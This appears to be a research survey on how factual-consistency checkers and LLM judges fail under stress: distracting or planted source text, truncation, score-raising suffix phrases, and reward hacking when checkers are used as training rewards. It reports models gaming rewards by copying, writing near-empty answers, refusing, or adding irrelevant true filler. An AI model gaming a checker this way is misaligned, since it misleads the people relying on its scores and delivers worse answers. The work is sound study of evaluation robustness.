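Extra text in the source can raise a false claim's score, just as copied sentences in the claim can. Suppose the source reads, "The Harwick ferry resumed service on Tuesday. Engineers had replaced a faulty valve," and the false claim is "The ferry resumed service on Monday." A checker compares the claim with each source sentence and keeps the highest score. Adding a sentence about another ferry to the source raises the claim's score if the checker rates that sentence a better match than either original sentence.

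| Source sentence | Probability that it entails the claim |
|---|---|
| The Harwick ferry resumed service on Tuesday. | 0.02 |
| Engineers had replaced a faulty valve. | 0.03 |
| *Added:* The Selby ferry resumed service on Monday. | 0.96 |

The claim's score rises from 0.03 to 0.96. The NLI model's score for each pair is reasonable, since the added sentence does imply that a ferry resumed service on Monday. The error comes from taking the maximum, which discards the first sentence's contradiction of the claim.

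When a checker takes the maximum score over source sentences, adding sentences can raise that score but never lower it, so length alone makes false acceptance more likely. If an NLI model wrongly gives a high score to one unrelated sentence in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, then the probability that at least one of $M$ unrelated sentences gets a high score is $1 - 0.999^M$, which is about 5% for 50 sentences and 39% for 500.

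Changes to a source differ in what they do to the correct verdict. The examples here all concern the Harwick ferry.

| Change to the source | Example | Effect on the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text added | A paragraph about the harbour café | None |
| Near-match added | The Selby ferry's reopening on Monday | None |
| Evidence removed or replaced | The sentence about Tuesday deleted | "Resumed on Tuesday" becomes unsupported |
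| False evidence planted | "The Harwick ferry resumed service on Monday" in place of the true sentence | "Resumed on Monday" becomes supported, though it is false |

### Irrelevant text and near-matches

Irrelevant documents only slightly reduce a recent LLM judge's ability to find errors. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in answers from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG outputs in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The judge found 92.3% of the marked errors when given the right source. Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents lowered that rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. Another language model decided whether each reported error matched a marked one, so the exact figures depend partly on how loosely it matched them.

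Near-matches should fool checkers more often because they share the claim's wording, but they are also harder to write without changing the correct label. For example, "All the region's ferries resumed service on Monday" supports the claim about Harwick, even though it looks like a distractor. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which tests how reasoning models handle distracting context, gives a language model the question, the right answer and the distractor, and has it reject any distractor that contains or implies the answer. A test of consistency checkers needs the same kind of screening, with the claim in place of the answer.

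### Sources that exceed the checker's limit

Every model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. The simplest way to handle a longer source is truncation, which keeps the beginning and drops the rest. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer stating that a contract permits termination with 30 days' notice. If the relevant clause comes late in the file, a checker that covers only the first part can't verify the answer.

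Researchers built a test from 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged about 17,500 tokens. A language model wrote the answers and planted errors in half of them. A detector with an 8,000-token limit truncated 95% of the samples and caught 6% of the errors. Their own detector, with a 32,000-token limit, truncated none and caught 55%.

The missing evidence that Liu and colleagues blame can't fully explain the result. A checker that followed the strict definition would flag more text when it couldn't find support, but this one flagged very little. It may have learned to treat an answer as supported unless something in the text it is given conflicts with that answer.

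The detector with the larger limit still made many mistakes. Its recall of 0.55 and F1 of 0.50 imply that fewer than half of its flags were correct. In a separate test, its underlying model could reliably use information up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled beyond 4,000. On RAGTruth, where the longest source has 2,632 tokens, the detector was worse than an 8,000-token detector at identifying incorrect words, with an F1 of 0.53 compared with 0.62.

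LLM judges can also fail to use a source that fits in their context window. Kumar and colleagues compared the same judge with and without the source. On long-document summaries, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

Truncation can remove most of a source even when it removes little on average. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) reports on a detector that read at most 1,800 tokens of source and 256 of answer. On the RAGBench dataset, it kept 94.9% of the source text on average, but only 11.7% in the worst case. It could not detect 72 of the marked errors because they lay outside the text it scored.

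Another approach is to divide the source into chunks and check the claim against each one. This keeps all the text but can separate evidence that belongs together. Suppose one chapter of a report says the ferry closed on 3 March, and a later chapter says it reopened on 17 March. The two chapters together support "The ferry was closed for two weeks", but neither does alone. If no chunk supports a claim, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore treats that result as provisional and checks the claim again against the full context.

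*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides each source several times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks. Large chunks can contain scattered evidence, while small ones make a single relevant sentence easier to find. This takes at most 31 checks per claim, however long the source is, but longer sources produce longer chunks. One-sixteenth of a 100,000-token regulatory filing is about 6,250 tokens, far longer than the single sentences early NLI models trained on.

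### Retrieved passages and the text around them

A checker can also search the source for the passages most similar to the claim and ignore the rest. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) notes that a checker that retrieves only a few chunks may miss the ones that support the claim. Retrieving more chunks takes more compute and, if the checker keeps only the highest score, makes a misleading passage more likely to determine the result.

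Mujahid and colleagues used retrieval in the long-document study that also tested rewording. They represented every sentence as a vector and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. For each summary sentence $s_j$, they retrieved the $K$ most similar source sentences. Write $d_{j,k}^{(w)}$ for the $k$-th of these together with the $w$ sentences on either side of it, and $\mathcal{M}$ for the checker. The score is

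$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{1\le k\le K}\; \mathcal{M}\bigl(s_j,\, d_{j,k}^{(w)}\bigr)$$

With $w = 0$, the checker sees each retrieved sentence alone. With $w = 2$, it sees five sentences at a time, which helps if the retrieved one is something like "The court rejected this complaint" and the complaint is in the sentence before. The average scores of the unedited summaries changed as follows when the window grew from $w = 0$ to $w = 2$:

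| Checker | Judgments | Stories | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

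Mujahid and colleagues describe the increases as improvements, but nobody had labelled these summaries, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. A wider window may supply missing context, or it may give the checker more text that resembles the claim. To tell which, a tester would also need to check whether the scores of unsupported summaries rise just as much. The table shows that a cut-off chosen for one window can't safely be used with another. With a cut-off of 0.5, AlignScore's average for the judgments would be rejected at $w = 0$ and accepted at $w = 2$.

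Kumar and colleagues did have labels, and their results support retrieval on short sources. When they showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Showing the judge everything except those sentences nearly tripled the false alarms, so the search had usually found the sentences that mattered. The sources were short texts from RAGTruth, so the experiment doesn't show whether three sentences would be enough for a novel or a court judgment.

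### Claims that resemble many parts of the source

Similarity search works best when one passage closely matches the claim. "The applicant was arrested on 4 May" probably has such a passage, but "The applicant's treatment was unlawful throughout" may resemble dozens of sentences and depend on several of them. Mujahid and colleagues measured this breadth as a claim's average similarity to all $n$ source sentences:

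$$\text{breadth} = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{x}_1) + \cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{x}_2) + \dots + \cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{x}_n)}{n}$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the vector for the claim and $\mathbf{x}_i$ the vector for source sentence $i$. They grouped claims by this number and compared average scores. Broader claims got lower scores on the judgments and, to a lesser degree, on the stories. AlignScore and BARTScore dropped sharply, the two versions of SummaC more gradually, and UniEval and MiniCheck least.

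On the research papers, many checkers gave broader claims *higher* scores. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that a claim may resemble many sentences there because several papers state the same fact, which makes support easier to find. The measure of breadth can therefore indicate scattered evidence in one collection and repeated evidence in another.

They interpret the lower scores as a loss of reliability. That is plausible for checkers that look for a close local match, but broad claims may also contain more real errors, since a summariser has to combine more material to write them. Distinguishing correct low scores from false rejections requires labels.

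### Evidence removed or replaced

A strict checker should reject an answer when retrieval returns the wrong document, even if the answer is faithful to the right one. Kumar and colleagues imitated this failure by giving their judge the source of a different answer, matched for task and length. On error-free answers, the judge reported 20.9 errors on average, compared with 7.5 when it had the true source and 12.4 when it had none. They count these as false alarms because the answers agree with their real sources. Under the strict definition, many of the reported errors are correct and the fault lies with the retrieval, but users would still see a good answer flagged.

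Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, separated a wrong document from an incomplete one. Their detector works only when the developer can read the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer. It averages the activations for eight important answer words into one vector $a$ and compares it with a vector $e$ for the evidence, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-e)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-e)}$$

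The matrix $\Sigma$, estimated from sample data, describes how the vectors normally vary. Dividing by it gives more weight to differences in directions where the vectors vary little. The detector flags an answer when the distance exceeds a set limit.

For the stress test, Yu and colleagues took 400 supported answers from each of two datasets and made three unsupported versions of each case: one with a contradiction, one with evidence on a similar topic from the wrong source, and one with only part of the evidence. The table shows the ROC AUC for distinguishing each version from the supported one, for two of the four answering models they tested.

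| Unsupported version | PubMedQA, Llama 3 | PubMedQA, Qwen2.5 | HotpotQA, Llama 3 | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| Wrong source | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.976 | 0.965 |
| Partial evidence | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.836 |

Partial evidence was clearly hardest on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. Removing one document leaves evidence that is about the right subject but lacks some of the facts needed. With an AUC of 0.836, the detector ranked about one in six pairs wrongly. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts, partial evidence was slightly easier for the Llama models than a wrong source.

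One example raises doubts about Yu and colleagues' labels. The answer says that a therapy reduces mortality, while the remaining evidence says only that "therapy was evaluated in 100 patients". The detector rejected the answer, and they list the rejection as a false alarm, although the evidence doesn't support the answer. They also didn't run their GPT-4o judge on the stress test, so the test can't show whether reading activations handles partial evidence better than reading the text.

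A more direct test of whether a checker needs its evidence is to delete whatever it cites. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, did this repeatedly:

1. The model labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites sentences from the source.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences.
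3. The model judges the same claim against what remains, and they delete any new citations.

When the deciding evidence is removed, the model should answer that it lacks information. In one example, Llama 3 8B correctly accepts the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence establishing the claim is removed, the model still accepts it and cites another sentence that doesn't establish it.

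The models often kept their original verdicts even after repeated deletions. After one deletion, a model might keep its verdict because the document states the same fact elsewhere, but this becomes less likely with each further deletion. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on knowledge from their training.

### Sources that contradict what a judge remembers

Remembered knowledge is hard to detect when the source is true, because memory and evidence favour the same verdict. Ramprasad and Wallace separated them with ConflictBank, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia and false variants of those facts. Each false variant comes with an article rewritten to agree with it. They had GPT-4o mini score true and false summaries against both kinds of article:

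| Article | True summary | False summary |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Supported | Unsupported |
| Counterfactual | Unsupported | Supported |

A judge that used only the article would separate supported from unsupported summaries equally well whether the article was factual or counterfactual. GPT-4o mini's score gap between the two was significantly smaller with counterfactual articles (p < 0.001), where the unsupported summary was true in the real world. It scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases with counterfactual articles and 0.2% with factual ones.

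Such reversals are about fifteen times as common when memory and source disagree, but they remain rare. The narrower gap may matter more in practice, at least for filters that use a single cut-off. Ramprasad and Wallace chose Wikipedia because language models know it well, so the effect should be weaker for private documents such as meeting notes. Some rewritten articles may also have kept traces of the original fact, which would justify a lower score for the "supported" summary.

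Newer models vary widely in how much accuracy they lose when the reference text is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 judges whether an answer matched a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one of the same type. For example, when a question about a goalkeeper had Gianluigi Buffon as its reference answer, the replacement was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judges should have marked as correct any answer that matched the new reference. The table shows how many percentage points some of the judges lost on four sets of questions.

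| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Two further results suggest that memory is the cause. The loss nearly vanished when the wrong reference was the answer the judge would have given. Losses were also larger for facts that never change, such as those in SciQ's science questions, than for facts that change quickly.

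Lee and colleagues stress that strong judges remain vulnerable, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary version. Prompting a model to reason step by step was less dependable. GPT-4o's loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with such a prompt.

The test may exaggerate the risk for consistency checking. A bare name that makes no sense as an answer looks like a data-entry error, whereas a source document usually gives a false statement some context. GPT-4o lost between 8.4 and 22.0 points when the wrong references were more plausible.

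Experiments closer to ordinary checking found smaller effects. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares text that models wrote from factual and counterfactual inputs. On a 1-to-5 faithfulness scale, the judge Kimi rated the counterfactual versions only 0.049 lower on average, and DeepSeek rated them 0.177 lower. Neither judge penalised sentences it believed to be counterfactual more than human annotators did.

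Kumar and colleagues tested how well judges can check claims from memory, without the source. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, three judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. Most of their ability on this benchmark therefore came from the source. Memory is likely to cause errors mainly when a source contradicts a well-known fact, as fiction, outdated reports and newly changed information often do.

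### Planted evidence

An attacker who can edit the source can get a false claim accepted without fooling the checker. If the attacker adds a false sentence saying that the Harwick ferry resumed service on Monday, the checker is correct to accept a claim that matches it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their detector, which measures agreement with the evidence, not whether the evidence is true. If the source still contains the true sentence, it contradicts itself, and the definition of support doesn't settle which verdict is right.

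Planted text is a more direct threat to fact-checking systems, which retrieve evidence to decide whether a claim is true in the world. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, had the language model Gemma 3 12B write five misleading sentences for every training claim in two datasets. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick pay for contractors, Gemma wrote in one planted sentence that "internal audits reveal no record" of such a campaign.

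The planted sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence collection for the RAWFC dataset and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW, but they filled up to 35.2% of the retrieved places because Gemma had written them for those very claims. Qazi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the retrieved evidence. These are its average F1 scores over five training runs, with two different retrieval models:

| Dataset | Clean training evidence | Contaminated training evidence |
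|---|---|---|
| RAWFC (three labels) | 0.556 and 0.574 | 0.519 and 0.533 |
| LIAR-RAW (six labels) | 0.271 and 0.266 | 0.140 and 0.133 |

The drop is about 7% on RAWFC and about half on LIAR-RAW. However, the sentences were planted only in the training evidence, and the classifier was tested on clean evidence. The experiment shows that contamination can teach a classifier the wrong relation between evidence and labels, but not how often a planted sentence would mislead a properly trained checker that retrieved it.

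Qazi and colleagues also built GLAD, a filter that discards retrieved sentences that differ from the others in meaning and vocabulary. It caught 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, but one model wrote all of them, and the attacker knew nothing about the filter. An attacker who knew about it could copy the vocabulary of the genuine evidence, and a stronger model might write sentences that are harder to distinguish from that evidence.

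## What happens when a system searches for a checker's mistakes

In most of the stress tests described so far, people chose the edits without using the checker's scores. A system that searches tries many versions of a text and keeps the one the checker scores highest.

Suppose there are 20 ways to word a false claim about the Harwick ferry, and the checker wrongly accepts one of them. A test set containing one wording, picked at random, reveals the mistake 5% of the time, but a system that tries all 20 always finds it. A correctly labeled, fixed test set therefore gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a checker is. The same test set can still overstate how often the checker errs in ordinary use, where nobody is searching for its mistakes.

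Developers as well as attackers can search for a checker's mistakes. They do so when they generate ten summaries and publish the one with the best score, or when they train a summariser to score well.

### Retrying until a claim passes

The checker in the earlier example accepts 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones. If it filters 1,000 claims, 100 of which are unsupported, it passes 834. Of those, 33 (4%) are unsupported, compared with 10% before filtering.

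Now suppose the writer rewords each rejected claim, up to five versions in all, and never corrects the error in an unsupported one. If the checker's mistakes on different versions are independent, the probability that at least one version of an unsupported claim passes is

$$1 - 0.67^5 \approx 0.86$$

Nearly all supported claims would also pass. About 9% of the claims that passed would then be unsupported, so the filter would achieve almost nothing.

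The checker's mistakes on the five versions are unlikely to be independent, because all five contain the same error. How much retrying helps depends on how its mistakes are spread across claims. In each row of this table, a single version of an unsupported claim passes 33% of the time on average.

| Chance that one version passes | At least one of five passes |
|---|---|
| 33% for every claim | 86% |
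| 60% for half the claims, 6% for the other half | 63% |
| 100% for a third of the claims, 0% for the rest | 33% |

Real checkers probably fall between the extremes. All 22 models in Thorat and colleagues' test accepted the same 60 unsupported summaries, which suggests that some errors are much easier to get past a checker than others. But rewording changes many checkers' scores, so a second attempt can help. A writer that sees its scores could exceed 86%, because it can use each rejection to aim the next version at the checker's weaknesses.

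### Phrases that work on many texts

An attacker can also search once and reuse the result. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that raise an LLM judge's score when added to the end of any text. Their method builds a phrase one word at a time. It tries every word in a vocabulary, keeps the one that gives the highest average score over a small set of texts, and then looks for the next word. If $\delta$ is the phrase so far, $s$ the judge's score and $V$ the vocabulary, the next word is

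$$w^* = \arg\max_{w\in V}\; \underset{x}{\text{average}}\; s(x + \delta + w)$$

They ran this search on Flan-T5, a three-billion-parameter model, using 40 machine-written summaries. They then added the phrases to summaries of other articles and had other models judge the results. Consistency with the article was one of the qualities they attacked. The phrases could make Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 give top marks regardless of the text, although the search had never used those models. A five-token phrase was enough to raise scores greatly. Judges that compared two texts and picked the better one were much harder to fool than judges that marked one text at a time.

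Those judges are now old, and the result may not carry over to newer ones. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 attacks on a wider range of judges, which rated general quality and not just consistency with a source. A combination of ready-made manipulations was the most effective attack on all four judges in the main comparison. Phrases from vocabulary searches transferred poorly, though each search stopped at a fixed limit and might have done better with more time. Summarisation was among the most vulnerable tasks, much more so than mathematics and logic. A commercial judge run by Alibaba resisted the standard attacks but gave inflated scores to optimised text with a long ending.

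The fixed filler phrases that Ramprasad and Wallace tried hardly affected GPT-4o mini, but they had not searched for phrases that would work on that model. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) used guided searches against decision models, on tasks other than consistency checking. The searches found outside comments that added no facts but reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and 47% to 67% of those by five other models.

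### Keeping the highest-scoring draft

Choosing among drafts is a gentler kind of search, because every candidate is something the writer would have produced anyway. The winner tends to be a draft that is good, one that the checker overrates, or both. Suppose each draft's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's lead in score is then real and half is error. In units of the standard deviation of quality, the expected leads are:

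| Drafts | Lead in score | Lead in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Selection helps in this model even though the checker is poor, but the more drafts there are, the more the winner's score overstates its quality. Selection does more damage when the checker's errors are systematic, for example when it overrates drafts that leave things out.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measure *selection error*, the probability that a program prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counted as half. This is roughly the opposite of pairwise ranking accuracy. They studied explanations of why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, which is not a consistency task. A program that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance.

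*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, 2025) used selection to prepare training data. Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest share of supported claims according to VeriScore, the metric that relies on web searches. After the model was trained on the selected answers, its share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, averaged over six test sets. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, and a model can easily make fewer errors by claiming less. Some of the change may also have come from learning to reason before answering, which was part of the same training.

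They next trained the model on pairs of answers, one with a much higher score than the other. Because the better-scoring answer is often shorter, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The share of supported claims reached 67.8%, and answers regained their detail. But GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Training on the checker's scores

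In reinforcement learning, the writer produces texts, the checker scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring texts more likely. After many rounds, the writer may regularly produce texts it almost never wrote before. Choosing among its drafts could not achieve this. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the writer drifts from the original model.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an NLI model as the reward. Their summariser started from a poor position, because it had learned from BBC summaries that often contain information missing from the article. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary. These are the results for their largest model, with 11 billion parameters:

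| Summariser | Entailed, according to the reward model | Supported, according to people | Length in tokens | Tokens also in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| After, strong KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| After, weak KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

The summaries became shorter and used more of the article's vocabulary, but they didn't copy long passages. Training with the weak penalty raised the reward model's figure by 31 points and the human figure by 29, so most of the gain was real. People also found these summaries more concise and better at covering the main points. The NLI model was far more lenient than the human raters before and after training, partly because the raters were told to reject a summary for even a slight deviation.

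Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict flipped during training to see what had changed. In 27 of them, the summariser had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a broader one, for example by saying that astronauts had returned to Earth rather than that they had landed in Florida. Such changes make a summary safer and, up to a point, may also improve it. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went well past that point and wrote summaries about half as long as the human-written ones.

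Some errors survived because the reward didn't penalise them. People judged 39 of 100 summaries from the weak-penalty model unsupported. In 28 of those, the fault was an added detail, usually a name, number, place or job title, that wasn't in the article. The NLI model had accepted most of them.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a more extreme collapse. The task was to write a summary faithful to every article in a group, and the reward came from a classifier that judged faithfulness with 79% accuracy. After training, more than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, so its training did not determine how it would score them. Pang and colleagues concede that the articles technically entail an almost empty summary. The high scores were therefore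 arguably correct, but the reward did not require summaries to be informative.

Pang and colleagues also built an artificial case, unrelated to consistency checking, to show that a classifier can have high test accuracy and still be easy to exploit. They trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids on a million examples, including 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. Those 500 were the only examples that ended in 7. The classifier scored 99.3% on held-out grids, yet it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. When they used it as a reward for generating grids, the average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of the generated grids came to end in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

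### Copying, empty sentences and refusals

In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (October 2026), the most detailed study of a consistency checker as a reward, Pham, Vu and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepted. They also tried two common safeguards, a KL penalty and a penalty for copying, as well as training on pairs of answers ranked by the reward. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. All columns except length are percentages.

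| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Checker's reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| Pairs of answers | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

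An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts when given only the question as its source, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

With the checker's reward alone, the model copied almost twice as large a share of its words, wrote less than a fifth as much and gave fewer of the expected answers. Each penalty suppressed the behaviour it targeted, but the model found other ways to score well. When copying was penalised, it declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

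Copying pays because copied sentences really are safer. Let $\rho$ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and $s_a$ the same share for sentences the model writes itself. The reward is then

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

According to RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others were unsupported. At those rates, a checker that made no mistakes would give an average reward of 98.1% to a model that only copied and 87.8% to one that wrote everything itself, so a better checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy. Pham and colleagues wanted a model whose own sentences were reliable, but the reward measured how many sentences were supported, including copied ones.

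The training algorithm makes the problem worse. GRPO, a standard method, compares several answers to the same question and gives every word in an answer the same credit, so a weak sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Pham and colleagues calculated which sentences GRPO would reinforce in answers from the untrained models. Among sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would make 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of the supported sentences that the model had written itself and that went beyond the question.

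With KL-penalised training, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences that an independent judge found unsupported fell from 4.65% to 3.92%, averaged over five sets of questions. Part of that drop may have come from the model leaving out risky sentences. Across all four models, two LLM judges preferred the answers from KL-penalised training to the original ones only about 43% of the time.

When Chen and colleagues at Meta moved on to reinforcement learning, they found a different shortcut. The model added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, it answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes by giving his profession and then listing facts about immigration law. Rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share from 45.0% to 69.7% and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0. Adding a bonus for more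 supported claims raised these to 74.5% and 38.3. However, GPT-4o rated the new answers better than the original model's only 43.5% of the time without the bonus and 36.9% with it.

Developers have also applied this kind of reward to a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks whether the evidence entails each sentence of the reasoning, and the reward combines the average result with the correctness of the answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) used the checker HHEM-2.1 for a similar purpose. During training, a separate program compared each sentence with the text before it to detect reward hacking, and it raised the most alarms for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

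### How accepted errors grow during training

None of these experiments tracked what share of newly accepted text was wrong as training went on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did so for language models that decided whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met each criterion on a list, rather than for consistency checkers. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model being trained had newly gained credit, and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

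| Verifier used as the reward | Medical: wrong among new credits | Science: wrong among new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | from 39% to 65% | from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

GPT-4o mini's errors would have seemed much less serious if it had been checked only on the untrained model's answers, where it wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the scientific ones. These percentages cover all criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with error rates among new credits, but they couldn't have shown that the errors would multiply during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

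Anyone who tests consistency checkers would recognize these errors. In 36.0% of the cases where the verifier wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer did not say, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different point. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

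Whether training exploits a verifier depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as the number. Arunkumar and colleagues could calculate the true quality of every explanation because they knew which facts had determined each decision. One of their verifiers rewarded explanations whose listed facts were enough to settle the decision, without penalising unnecessary ones. The model learned to list almost everything, and its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and an LLM judge did no measurable harm in this setting. This suggests that a consistency checker with a predictable weakness, such as failing to penalise filler, is riskier as a reward than one that makes the same number of random mistakes.

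A rising reward can't tell a developer which of these things is happening. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show why with a general model of any verifier that accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of outputs that are correct is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and $q$ from 0.2 to 0.6. The reward has gone up by 0.3, but correct outputs have fallen from 40% to 32%. Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

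$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p} > 0$$

The left side is the loss from accepted outputs becoming wrong, and the right side is the gain from accepting more outputs. Wrong outputs can also lead to more wrong outputs, because the more of them the verifier accepts, the more they influence the next update.

Moya and colleagues then prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training record. The record contains the outputs and the verdicts, and it would be identical if every accepted output were correct, so the developer needs labels from another source.

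### Which stress-test failures appear in training

Training favours a text only if it scores higher than the alternatives, so it doesn't amplify every weakness that a stress test finds. Copied text and filler can raise a score, so training can reinforce them. When a checker misses a swapped number, the false claim usually scores no higher than the correct one, so training neither encourages nor discourages the error.

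| Failure found in stress tests | Evidence from training |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for copied text | Seen by Pham and colleagues; Roit and colleagues saw more shared vocabulary but little verbatim copying |
| High scores for saying little or nothing | Seen by Pang, Roit, Pham and their colleagues |
| High scores for true but irrelevant statements | Seen by Chen and colleagues, with a checker that used web evidence |
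| Acceptance of added names, numbers and job titles | Such errors remained after training in Roit and colleagues' experiment, which doesn't show that training increased them |
| Acceptance of swapped names, changed numbers and negations | Inferred |
| Higher scores for phrases that vouch for the text | Inferred |
| False acceptance caused by distracting source text | Inferred, and likely to matter only if the writer also chooses the passages |

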